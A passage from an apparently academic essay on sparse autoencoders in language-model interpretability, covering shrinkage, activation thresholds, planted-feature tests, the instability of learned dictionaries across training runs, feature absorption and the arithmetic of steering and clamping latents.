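| Latent | Direction | Dot product | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | (1, 0) | −1.7 | −1.8 | 0 |
| "bridge" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "question" | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.06 | −1.16 | 0 |

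The decoder returns 3 times the "bridge" direction, which is (−1.8, 2.4). The errors are 0.1 and 0.2, so the squared error is 0.05. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.6 and the total is 0.65.

A value of 3.1 for "bridge" would have lowered the squared reconstruction error to 0.04 but raised the penalty to 0.62 and the total to 0.66. Training therefore produces values that are slightly too low, an effect called shrinkage. Several newer designs avoid it. A gated SAE uses one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine its strength. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any value above the threshold unchanged. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest values in each vector and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors can have more active latents than others.

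### Where "on" and "off" come from

In the example, "bridge" is on and the other two latents are off, but it is the encoder that draws this sharp line. The activation vector itself has some extent along nearly every direction, and the amount varies continuously. Suppose that four texts give dot products of 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.1 for the same latent:

| Dot product | ReLU with a bias of −0.1 | JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 |
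|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The latent is active on three of the texts with the first encoder and on two with the second, although the layer's four states are the same in both cases. A TopK encoder has no fixed threshold. If *k* is 1, a latent with a value of 0.6 is on when every other latent is lower and off when another reaches 0.7. With BatchTopK, whether a latent is on can also depend on which other texts are in the training batch. Researchers replace the BatchTopK rule with a fixed threshold after training.

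A latent can also be inactive when its property is plainly present. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short", because a latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Training favors this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Two latents with a value of 1 and directions at right angles add 2 to the penalty, while one latent that points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a value of 1.41 and adds only 1.41. An inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the property is missing from the layer.

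A feature can vary in strength and still be discrete, just as a violin note is a distinct part of a chord however loudly it is played. But a discrete feature must sometimes be absent, and an SAE's threshold cannot establish that it is, because SAE training takes no account of how later parts of the network use the vector. Suppose a later unit takes the vector's dot product with the "bridge" direction and applies a ReLU with a bias of −0.5. Any dot product below 0.5 then gives an output of zero. The network itself sets this threshold, and the SAE's may be different.

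Some features may have no off state. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than 10 per cent of the words and word parts in a text, and in some cases more than half. Some of these latents track position in the text. Every word has a position, so this feature is more like a quantity that varies than an item that is either present or absent.

Some evidence suggests that networks have an approximate off state of their own. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the hidden units, or neurons, inside the blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available language model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons' activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most weak activations therefore contribute little to its predictions, at least when the strong ones are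 present. The result concerns neurons rather than SAE latents, and it suggests only a soft boundary between on and off, but it doesn't depend on an SAE.

### Tests with planted features

Researchers can test whether an SAE recovers the right features by building activation vectors from directions they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, then compared each true direction with the closest direction the SAE had learned.

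When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 true directions. Yet these three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the vectors' total squared variation around their average. So an SAE can find the true features, but it can also reconstruct the vectors fairly well using the wrong ones.

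In a second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

These vectors were more crowded than those in a real model. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is √20/√100, or about 0.45. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, it would be about 0.26. The failure rates may therefore be higher than they would be in real models, but crowding can't fully explain the failures, because TopK succeeded on the same vectors. Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent of one another, and they expect the correlations in real networks to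 make recovery harder.

### Dictionaries for real models

Researchers have mostly judged dictionaries for real models by whether people can understand the latents. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for a single-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). For latents that responded to an easily defined kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they calculated how much more likely that kind of text was when the latent was active. They also used a 14-point scale to score how understandable individual units were. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the model's median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

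In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on vectors from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at once. Many were never active in a sample of ten million words and word parts. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent were inactive throughout the sample, which left roughly 12 million working latents.

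To check four of the latents, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each latent matched the texts that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies it). They had picked latents with straightforward meanings and warned that these were not representative of the whole dictionary.

One of the four features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. This seems better evidence than the ratings that the SAE discovered the feature, because nothing in the SAE's training connected pictures of the bridge with its name. The model's activations for the two must already have had something in common along that direction.

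### Random networks and random dictionaries

The ratings are weaker evidence because latents can make sense to people even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents based on texts that activated them, then used the descriptions to pick out other texts that activated them.

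In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which fits with what Bricken and colleagues had found earlier, that such scores differed between trained and random one-layer models. In a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, the scores were close to chance.

The latents in the random models could detect words because even a random network usually gives each word its own fixed vector, and some of that information survives in later layers. A direction for the word "bridge" can therefore exist without any training. But the random models' latents stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth, while the trained models' latents responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted considerably more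 meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

A feature can thus be in the activation vectors before anyone trains an SAE, even if the network has not learned to represent it. As with Hänni and colleagues' layer of random weights, the feature is explicit only if some part of the network reads it, and a good description of a latent is no evidence that any part does.

Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, in which each dictionary direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. A language model given written descriptions of the latents predicted which texts would activate them with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary SAE and 50 per cent for guessing. In another SAE design, the restricted version explained 79 per cent of the variance and the ordinary one 85 per cent.

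This is weaker evidence than it looks that the learned directions hardly matter, because the restriction was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows an overlap of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this layer typically overlap by about 0.02, so the restricted dictionary could still learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 58 per cent, and even then the encoder could learn when to activate each latent. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. That seems right, since a dictionary can score highly on these tests and still be far from the true one.

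### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained part were only noise, the model should work equally well without it. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's vectors with reconstructions from the best available SAEs usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing vectors in several layers could make its predictions even worse.

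A common measure, "loss recovered", made the damage look smaller. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, but 2.3 with the reconstructions and 12 with the whole vector set to zero. The reconstructions avoid 9.7 of the 10 points of error that the zeros add, so they score 97 per cent. But zeros are a very weak baseline, and an increase from 2.0 to 2.3 may undo a large amount of training. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that the measure "gives misleadingly big numbers".

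Later designs rebuild vectors more accurately, though Barez and colleagues note that this doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. The network evidently uses information that these dictionaries omit. Some of it may belong to rare features that have no latent of their own, as the planted-feature tests suggest, in which case the layer contains more tokens than the SAE lists. But some of it may not consist of separate features, so even a larger dictionary might describe only part of what the layer represents.

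### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have also done poorly against simpler methods at detecting chosen concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) reviews two large comparisons. In one, which used 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, SAE latents added no predictive power to a simple linear reader trained on the model's activation vectors. In the other, which tested 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Simpler methods also did better at steering a model's output towards a chosen concept.

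Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by pointing out that all these tests start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. An SAE's advantage is that it produces a list of concepts nobody specified in advance. For example, researchers have used SAEs to look for concepts that predict how much attention a news headline will get, or whether a Republican or a Democrat gave a speech in Congress. Others have used related methods to find out what a language model represents while it adds numbers or finishes a poem.

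This is a good defence of SAEs as a research tool, since a list of candidates can be useful even if many are wrong. It is a weaker argument that the latents are the network's own features. The weak detection results suggest that latents often fail to match the concepts people ask about. The network may divide things up differently from us, or the SAE may divide them badly, and we can't tell which from detection tests alone.

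### Where researchers stood in late 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority in 2025 after the negative results. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a wider move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, shifting from trying to break models down completely into understandable components towards work that could help AI safety sooner (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026).

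Anthropic, however, had not abandoned SAEs. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. The company had also developed an alternative that produces no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It can show what a vector is about, but it doesn't divide the vector into separate terms, so it doesn't determine how many tokens the vector contains.

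Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, questioned whether dictionaries are necessary. Researchers usually use them because single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of features and so don't divide a network "at its joints" (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early examples of this. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function when each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. Tigges and colleagues found that short written descriptions let a language model predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text.

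If these results hold up, many features may have their own neurons and so meet the requirement for separate parts, which superposed features fail. But the rest of the model would still contain superposition. Each neuron adds its output along a fixed direction to the running total that passes between blocks. A large model has far more neurons than this total has dimensions, so many of those directions must overlap, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

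Barez and colleagues recommend treating SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". They also point out that SAEs can recover understandable features where there is no superposition, so an SAE's success does not prove superposition.

### Is this the hidden code?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon admitted in 1990 that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one. Feature directions are now some reason to expect one. The Golden Gate Bridge latent also responds to images, which is hard to explain unless the model already had a direction that linked pictures and text, though no single unit had to represent the bridge. Features also seem to fit part of what Ramsey and colleagues meant by functional discreteness, since a feature can be strongly active on one occasion and have little or no effect on another.

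However, the code that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind would be in the weights, whereas SAEs describe activation vectors. An active latent for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that the model is processing something related to the bridge. It doesn't show where the model stores the information that the bridge is in San Francisco, or whether anyone could erase only that information. The latent also represents the bridge rather than a proposition about it.

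Even as a code for features, the dictionary was only partly in the network already. Some of its directions reflect structure that the network had before the SAE was trained, but the encoder creates the sharp line between on and off, and the choice of entries depends on the sparsity rule as well as the network. Two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors can produce substantially different dictionaries, whereas a computer file stored in scattered pieces has the same contents whichever program reads it.

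## Does a network have one definite list of features?

If superposed features are discrete tokens, there should be a fact about which features a layer can represent and where one ends and the next begins, just as there is a fact about which letters are on a printed page. Two people might list the letters in different orders, but if they disagree about which letters are there, at least one of them is wrong. If features are discrete in the same way, two feature dictionaries that disagree about the same layer can't both be right.

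*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature on it breaks down into others. Features can be discrete even if the list isn't complete or atomic. The letters on a page are discrete even if a list omits some, and a word is discrete even though it consists of letters. A lack of uniqueness is more serious, because it would suggest that the items depend on who makes the list.

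### The same layer with a different random start

An SAE starts training with random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and learned from the same vectors in the same order. The vectors came from a middle block of Pythia-160M as it processed eight billion words and word parts.

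The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a block of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

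The standard for a match was fairly loose. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, which is far closer than random directions in 768 dimensions would typically be but still leaves room for real differences. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to understand, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent to it in another SAE had a cosine of only 0.1.

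Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training problem, which has many different solutions that no small step would improve. Because training improves an SAE by small steps, it can end at any of these dictionaries. This explanation leaves open whether a correct list exists. In the tests with planted features by Korznikov and colleagues, one did exist, and three of the four SAE designs still missed nearly all of it. So the disagreement shows that most of these dictionaries can't be the definite list, if there is one.

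### Features that come back

Latents differ widely in how often they reappear across training runs, which an average over all latents does not show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, defined as a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder weights to match. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion words and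 word parts.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from the reconstructions did much more damage than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. The damage was greater both to the accuracy of the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original vector. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written descriptions and 11 per cent of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones.

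Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The descriptions of its latents could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random models, but few of the latents were stable. So the latents that recur in the trained GPT-2 reflect something it acquired in training. This seems to be the best evidence so far for a definite list, though only a partial one. However, all 96 SAEs followed the same sparsity rule, and if that rule favours a mistaken way of dividing up the vectors, the mistake will recur too.

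Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed, so these latents were not just noise. A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a group of directions, such as a plane for two directions that don't lie on one line. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a group of directions uses. It was 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions for the unstable latents and 80 to 81 per cent for the stable ones. The main directions of the subspace from one run also approximated the unstable latents of another run well.

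A subspace this large is bound to look fairly reproducible, because even a randomly chosen subspace with 60 per cent of a layer's dimensions captures, on average, 60 per cent of any vector's squared length. The match that Gerasimov and colleagues found seems closer than that, but the shared subspace takes up more than half of the layer's dimensions, so it is hardly a discrete item within the layer.

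They also built an artificial case to show how such instability could arise. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane, and each vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different random starts recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. As in the pentagon, a combination of those features can have more than one sparse description, and many other sets of directions in the plane fit the vectors about as well as the original 20.

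The researchers put twenty definite features into this artificial case, and they could recover some of them by grouping the vectors in which only one unstable latent was active. So there can be a definite list of features even when the latents are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would be a more detailed version of a smaller one.

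Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They mainly used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2. Adding a latent improves the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, but worsens it if the smaller SAE already covers that information, because the sum then includes the same contribution twice.

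The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 latents had nothing close to it. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which made unusually large errors on texts where those latents were active. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. This doesn't count against features being discrete, because a short list can leave out features that exist.

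Some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in a smaller one, as if the smaller SAE's latents had merged. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity rule favours the larger dictionary because fewer of its entries are active at once.

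There can still be a fact about the layer that favours the six. If it represents a coloured shape by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, the vectors for the combinations must satisfy

"blue square" + "red circle" = "blue circle" + "red square"

because both sides contain the same two colours and the same two shapes. Nine unrelated directions would not satisfy this. A researcher can check it without training an SAE, so the choice between six entries and nine isn't just a matter of taste, even though an SAE may choose badly.

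To look for merged latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it expressed a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

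Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic. But the meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A network might also place "Einstein" near "scientist" because the two often occur together, as the toy network of Prieto and colleagues did with "December" and "Christmas". The overlap would then be evidence that the features are related, and "Einstein" could still be a single item for any later part of the network that responds to it, for instance by making "relativity" a more likely next word.

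### Where does one feature end?

The boundary between features is hard to draw when one latent takes over part of what another represents, which researchers call absorption. The latent for "short" did this to the latent for words starting with S. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) gives the example of a latent for women's names that comes to represent women's names other than "Lily", which has its own latent. Few people would consider "women's names other than Lily" a natural feature.

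*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this effect with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. It compared simple linear readers, trained to detect a word's first letter from a model's activation vectors, with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. No SAE did as well as the linear readers. In one case study, the latent that had absorbed a first letter affected the model's output in place of the letter's own latent. Changing the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not remove it.

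To measure absorption, researchers first find the direction that carries the first letter, then select the latents that best detect the letter and count how often those latents miss a case (*Tree SAE*, 2026). A linear reader can still find the letter in the missed cases. The layer represents the first letter of "lion" in the same way as that of other words, and the exception exists only in the SAE's dictionary. So this feature has a definite boundary, and the SAE's latent doesn't match it. An SAE trained from another random start may well make the same kind of error, so a latent's recurrence doesn't prove that its boundaries are right.

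### When would every run give the same list?

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out conditions under which independent runs must agree. They call an SAE identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same active latents for each vector, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They point out that runs can agree without finding the network's own features, but that if runs disagree, at least some of them must be wrong.

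They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can be equally accurate and still activate different latents on the same vectors. This can happen in the pentagon, because A and C at full strength give the same state as B at strength 0.618.

Their main condition rules out such cases. Let **z** be a list of strengths and D**z** the vector that the dictionary builds from it. The condition is

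(1 − δ)‖**z**‖² ≤ ‖D**z**‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖**z**‖²

where δ is a small number. In words, the length of the vector must stay close to the length of the list of strengths. In the pentagon, subtracting one description of the ambiguous state from the other gives strengths of 1 for A, 1 for C and −0.618 for B. Their squares add up to 2.38, but the vector they build has length zero, which breaks the condition for any δ below 1.

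Older results require this for every possible combination of a given size, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations formed by pooling the active latents of two inputs that actually occur. They also assume that the reconstruction is accurate, that the strengths vary enough, and that no two features always occur together. If two features always occurred together, no amount of data could distinguish them from a single feature.

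They then changed the TopK design in three ways: they allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for breaking the condition, and used an encoder that refines its answer over several steps. They compared runs by the average cosine between matched directions and by the overlap of active latents, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one:

| Vectors | SAE design | Average cosine | Overlap of active latents |
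|---|---|---|---|
| planted random features | TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| planted random features | all three changes | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | negative strengths only | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | all three changes | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The design that was nearly perfect on planted features produced less consistent features on Pythia than an ordinary TopK SAE did, although it reconstructed the vectors more accurately than any of the others. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The same results would also be expected if Pythia's vectors were not sums of a few fixed directions. Uneven spacing of the directions doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since the same design still reached an overlap of 0.873 when the planted directions were clustered.

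Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a design that trains the first latents in the dictionary to do as much as possible without the later ones. In a test with planted features, this raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, the leading latents were more consistent between runs than those of related designs, but the average consistency over all latents was lower.

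### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

A network's features might be definite and still not form a dictionary. Bushnaq imagines a language model with a feature for each of a thousand animals, all within a subspace of fifty dimensions. Fifty other directions in the same subspace represent attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits (small parts of the network that carry out particular computations) use the animal features, for instance to retrieve facts about elephants, while others use the attributes. The direction for size might also represent the size of houses and economies.

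A two-dimensional version shows the difficulty. Let "large" be (1, 0), "furry" be (0, 1) and "bear" be (0.8, 0.6). When the model processes text about a bear, its state is (0.8, 0.6). We can describe this state as one unit of "bear", or as 0.8 of "large" and 0.6 of "furry". Later units that read along the "bear", "large" and "furry" directions receive 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the network has access to all three features.

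If we put all three features on one list and add them up at these strengths, we get (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the actual state. Halving every strength would correct the sum, but then the strengths wouldn't be the ones the network uses. So no dictionary can contain all three features at the strengths the network uses and still add up to the actual state. In the full example, an SAE would probably list the animals, because an animal takes one latent and its attributes take up to fifty. A circuit that depends only on size would then seem to depend on a thousand different animals.

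Several commenters on the example objected that an elephant in this model is just a bundle of attributes. The model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes, so the attributes seem to be the basic features. Bushnaq replied that some bundles are special because circuits respond to them. The problem would also remain if each animal had some further dimensions of its own.

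Bushnaq's reply seems right if an explicit representation is a token that some mechanism in the system can read. "Bear" and "large" both qualify, even though one is a combination of others, just as a written word and its letters are all tokens. But it is wrong to assume that the tokens in a state add up to that state, since a word adds no ink beyond that of its letters.

The example is imaginary, but Bushnaq suspects that real models contain many such cases. If so, disagreements between dictionaries are weaker evidence than they seem about whether the network has a definite list. The list would consist of what the circuits take as input, so researchers would have to study the circuits first and infer the features from them.

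### Features that fill a circle

Some features may need more than the single direction and strength described so far. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which the activation vectors for the days of the week, as reconstructed by a group of GPT-2 latents, lay on a loop. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, rotating it by two-sevenths of a turn would move every day to the day two places later, so a network could compute "two days after" with the same few weights for all seven. That computation would use each day's position on the circle and wouldn't need seven separate items.

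There is still a good reason to list seven features for the days of the week, since nothing falls between Monday and Tuesday. Time of day is different because every point on the circle could stand for a time. Suppose that an SAE describes each point with a single latent. It needs 32 latents to keep the squared error below 1 per cent everywhere on the circle, and 63 to keep it below 0.25 per cent. The number of latents depends on how much error we accept, and the set can start at any point on the circle. A larger dictionary would split these latents, and a different random initialisation would move them, even though the layer itself had not changed.

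Nelson and colleagues picture SAEs in general as covering curved surfaces, or manifolds, with flat patches. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of latents, so we should expect different runs to divide it differently.

One can reply that a stable subspace is as real as a stable direction. A clock hand is a single item that can point in any direction, and it is equally definite whether the dial is marked with twelve numbers or sixty. Similarly, a layer could contain one token for the time of day whose content varies continuously. On this view, it would be a mistake to count each latent around the circle as a separate token.

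This reply works well when the subspace is small and some part of the network uses it as a whole, but much less well for the region that Gerasimov and colleagues found. The unstable latents there range from punctuation to fragments of words, and nothing suggests that the network uses them together as one quantity. A subspace that takes up more than half of a layer is perhaps best seen as a region that may contain tokens we can't yet identify.

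### Could any list be complete?

Paulo and Belrose, citing Lewis Smith, note that hoping to list every feature in a model assumes the model has a single objective decomposition. Smith accepts that networks represent many things along directions, but doubts that a catalogue of simple features could describe the whole computation. A dictionary with one entry for every recorded vector would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

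Some features in a useful list might also have no meaning that we could find by looking at texts. A computer program often has a variable that counts how many times it has repeated a step. The program needs this variable, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so we can understand it only by seeing how the program uses it. If networks have features like this, the usual method of collecting the texts that activate a latent would not reveal what they represent.

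Smith also appeals to Dennett's notion of tacit representation. A chess program may choose one move over another because it has searched a huge number of continuations. It records the choice explicitly, but may contain no single item that represents the reason. Smith suggests that much of a network's knowledge could likewise lie in how it behaves and not in anything it explicitly stores.

The chess example limits what a list of features could explain, but it isn't evidence against the features themselves. A Turing machine has discrete symbols on its tape and a head whose rules are tacit, and we couldn't learn those rules from a list of the symbols. The counting variable matters more here because it suggests that a feature's identity depends on how the network uses it. Two researchers who knew only which texts activated a latent could reasonably disagree about which feature it was, or whether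 it was a feature at all.

Grindrod considers what features imply about meaning. Language models seem to fit holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, since the models place words with similar meanings near one another. But features seem to count against holism, because "king" may instead get its meaning from a combination of features such as "male", "royal" and "leader".

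Grindrod argues that latents could rebuild a vector without being the parts of its meaning. Suppose we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. We could rebuild every word from the columns, but the columns would have no meanings. Latents often do have understandable meanings, but Grindrod thinks these are far too specific to be the elements of other meanings. A random sample from Gemma-2-2B included latents for salt, air conditioning and pilot regulations. The largest dictionaries also have more latents than the language has words. Grindrod therefore treats features as being on the same level as words, with meanings that also depend on what lies near them.

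This kind of holism is compatible with discrete tokens. A queen in a pack of cards is a separate object, although its value depends on the other cards and the rules of the game. But Grindrod's version requires countable features, because it describes meaning as a network of relations, and a network connects separate points. Directions don't provide separate points, since there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning", so the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete.

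The answer is plausible for unrelated features, but it doesn't help with a continuous range such as the time of day, where every intermediate direction has a meaning. It also relies on our own sense of which meanings are possible, but what counts as a token depends on which differences the network responds to. If later units respond the same way to a whole range of directions, the range can count as one feature. If they respond differently to every direction in the range, it is better to count one token with varying content than to look for separate tokens.

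## Can one feature be changed while the others stay as they are?

So far, the evidence about which features a network has comes mostly from observing it, but researchers can also intervene. They pause a language model partway through its computation, change the activation vector of one layer, and let the later layers compute from the changed vector. If features are individually manipulable, such an edit can change one feature without changing the others.

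### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit, called steering, adds a multiple of a feature direction to the activation vector **x**. If **d** is the feature direction with length 1 and *a* is the size of the change, **x** becomes **x** + *a* **d**.

With an SAE, researchers can instead clamp a latent, which means holding it at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. The encoder computes the latents, the researcher overwrites one of them, the decoder rebuilds the vector, and the researcher adds back whatever the SAE had originally failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder only multiplies directions and adds them up, all this amounts to a single addition. If the latent had the value *f* and the researcher sets it to *c*, the result is

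**x** + (*c* − *f*)**d**

So clamping is steering with a push that depends on how strong the feature already was.

In an earlier example, an SAE with three latents gave the vector (−1.7, 2.6) a "bridge" value of 3.0 and left "French" and "question" off. Suppose a researcher clamps "bridge" and then runs the encoder again on the edited vector:

| "bridge" clamped to | Edited vector | "French" | "bridge" | "question" |
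|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (−5.9, 8.2) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | (1.9, −2.2) | 1.8 | 0 | 0.52 |

Strengthening "bridge" or removing it leaves the other two latents off. Clamping it to −3 turns both on, because their directions point partly away from the "bridge" direction. No text could produce −3, since the ReLU's output is never negative, but researchers often clamp latents below zero to suppress a feature more thoroughly.

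Removing a feature, or ablation, can mean setting its latent to zero or subtracting the state's whole component along the feature's direction, and the two can give different results. Suppose "French" is (1, 0) and "bridge" is (0.6, 0.8), with strengths of 2 and 3, so that the state is (3.8, 2.4). Subtracting 2 units of "French" leaves exact readings of 0 for "French" and 3 for "bridge". Subtracting the whole component along (1, 0) removes 3.8, including the 1.8 that "bridge" contributed, so the "French" reading drops to −1.8.

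The fourth kind of edit is a swap, which removes one feature and adds another in its place.

### How far a push spreads

Let **e** be the direction of some other feature, also of length 1, and suppose that the network reads this feature along its own direction. After the push, the reading is

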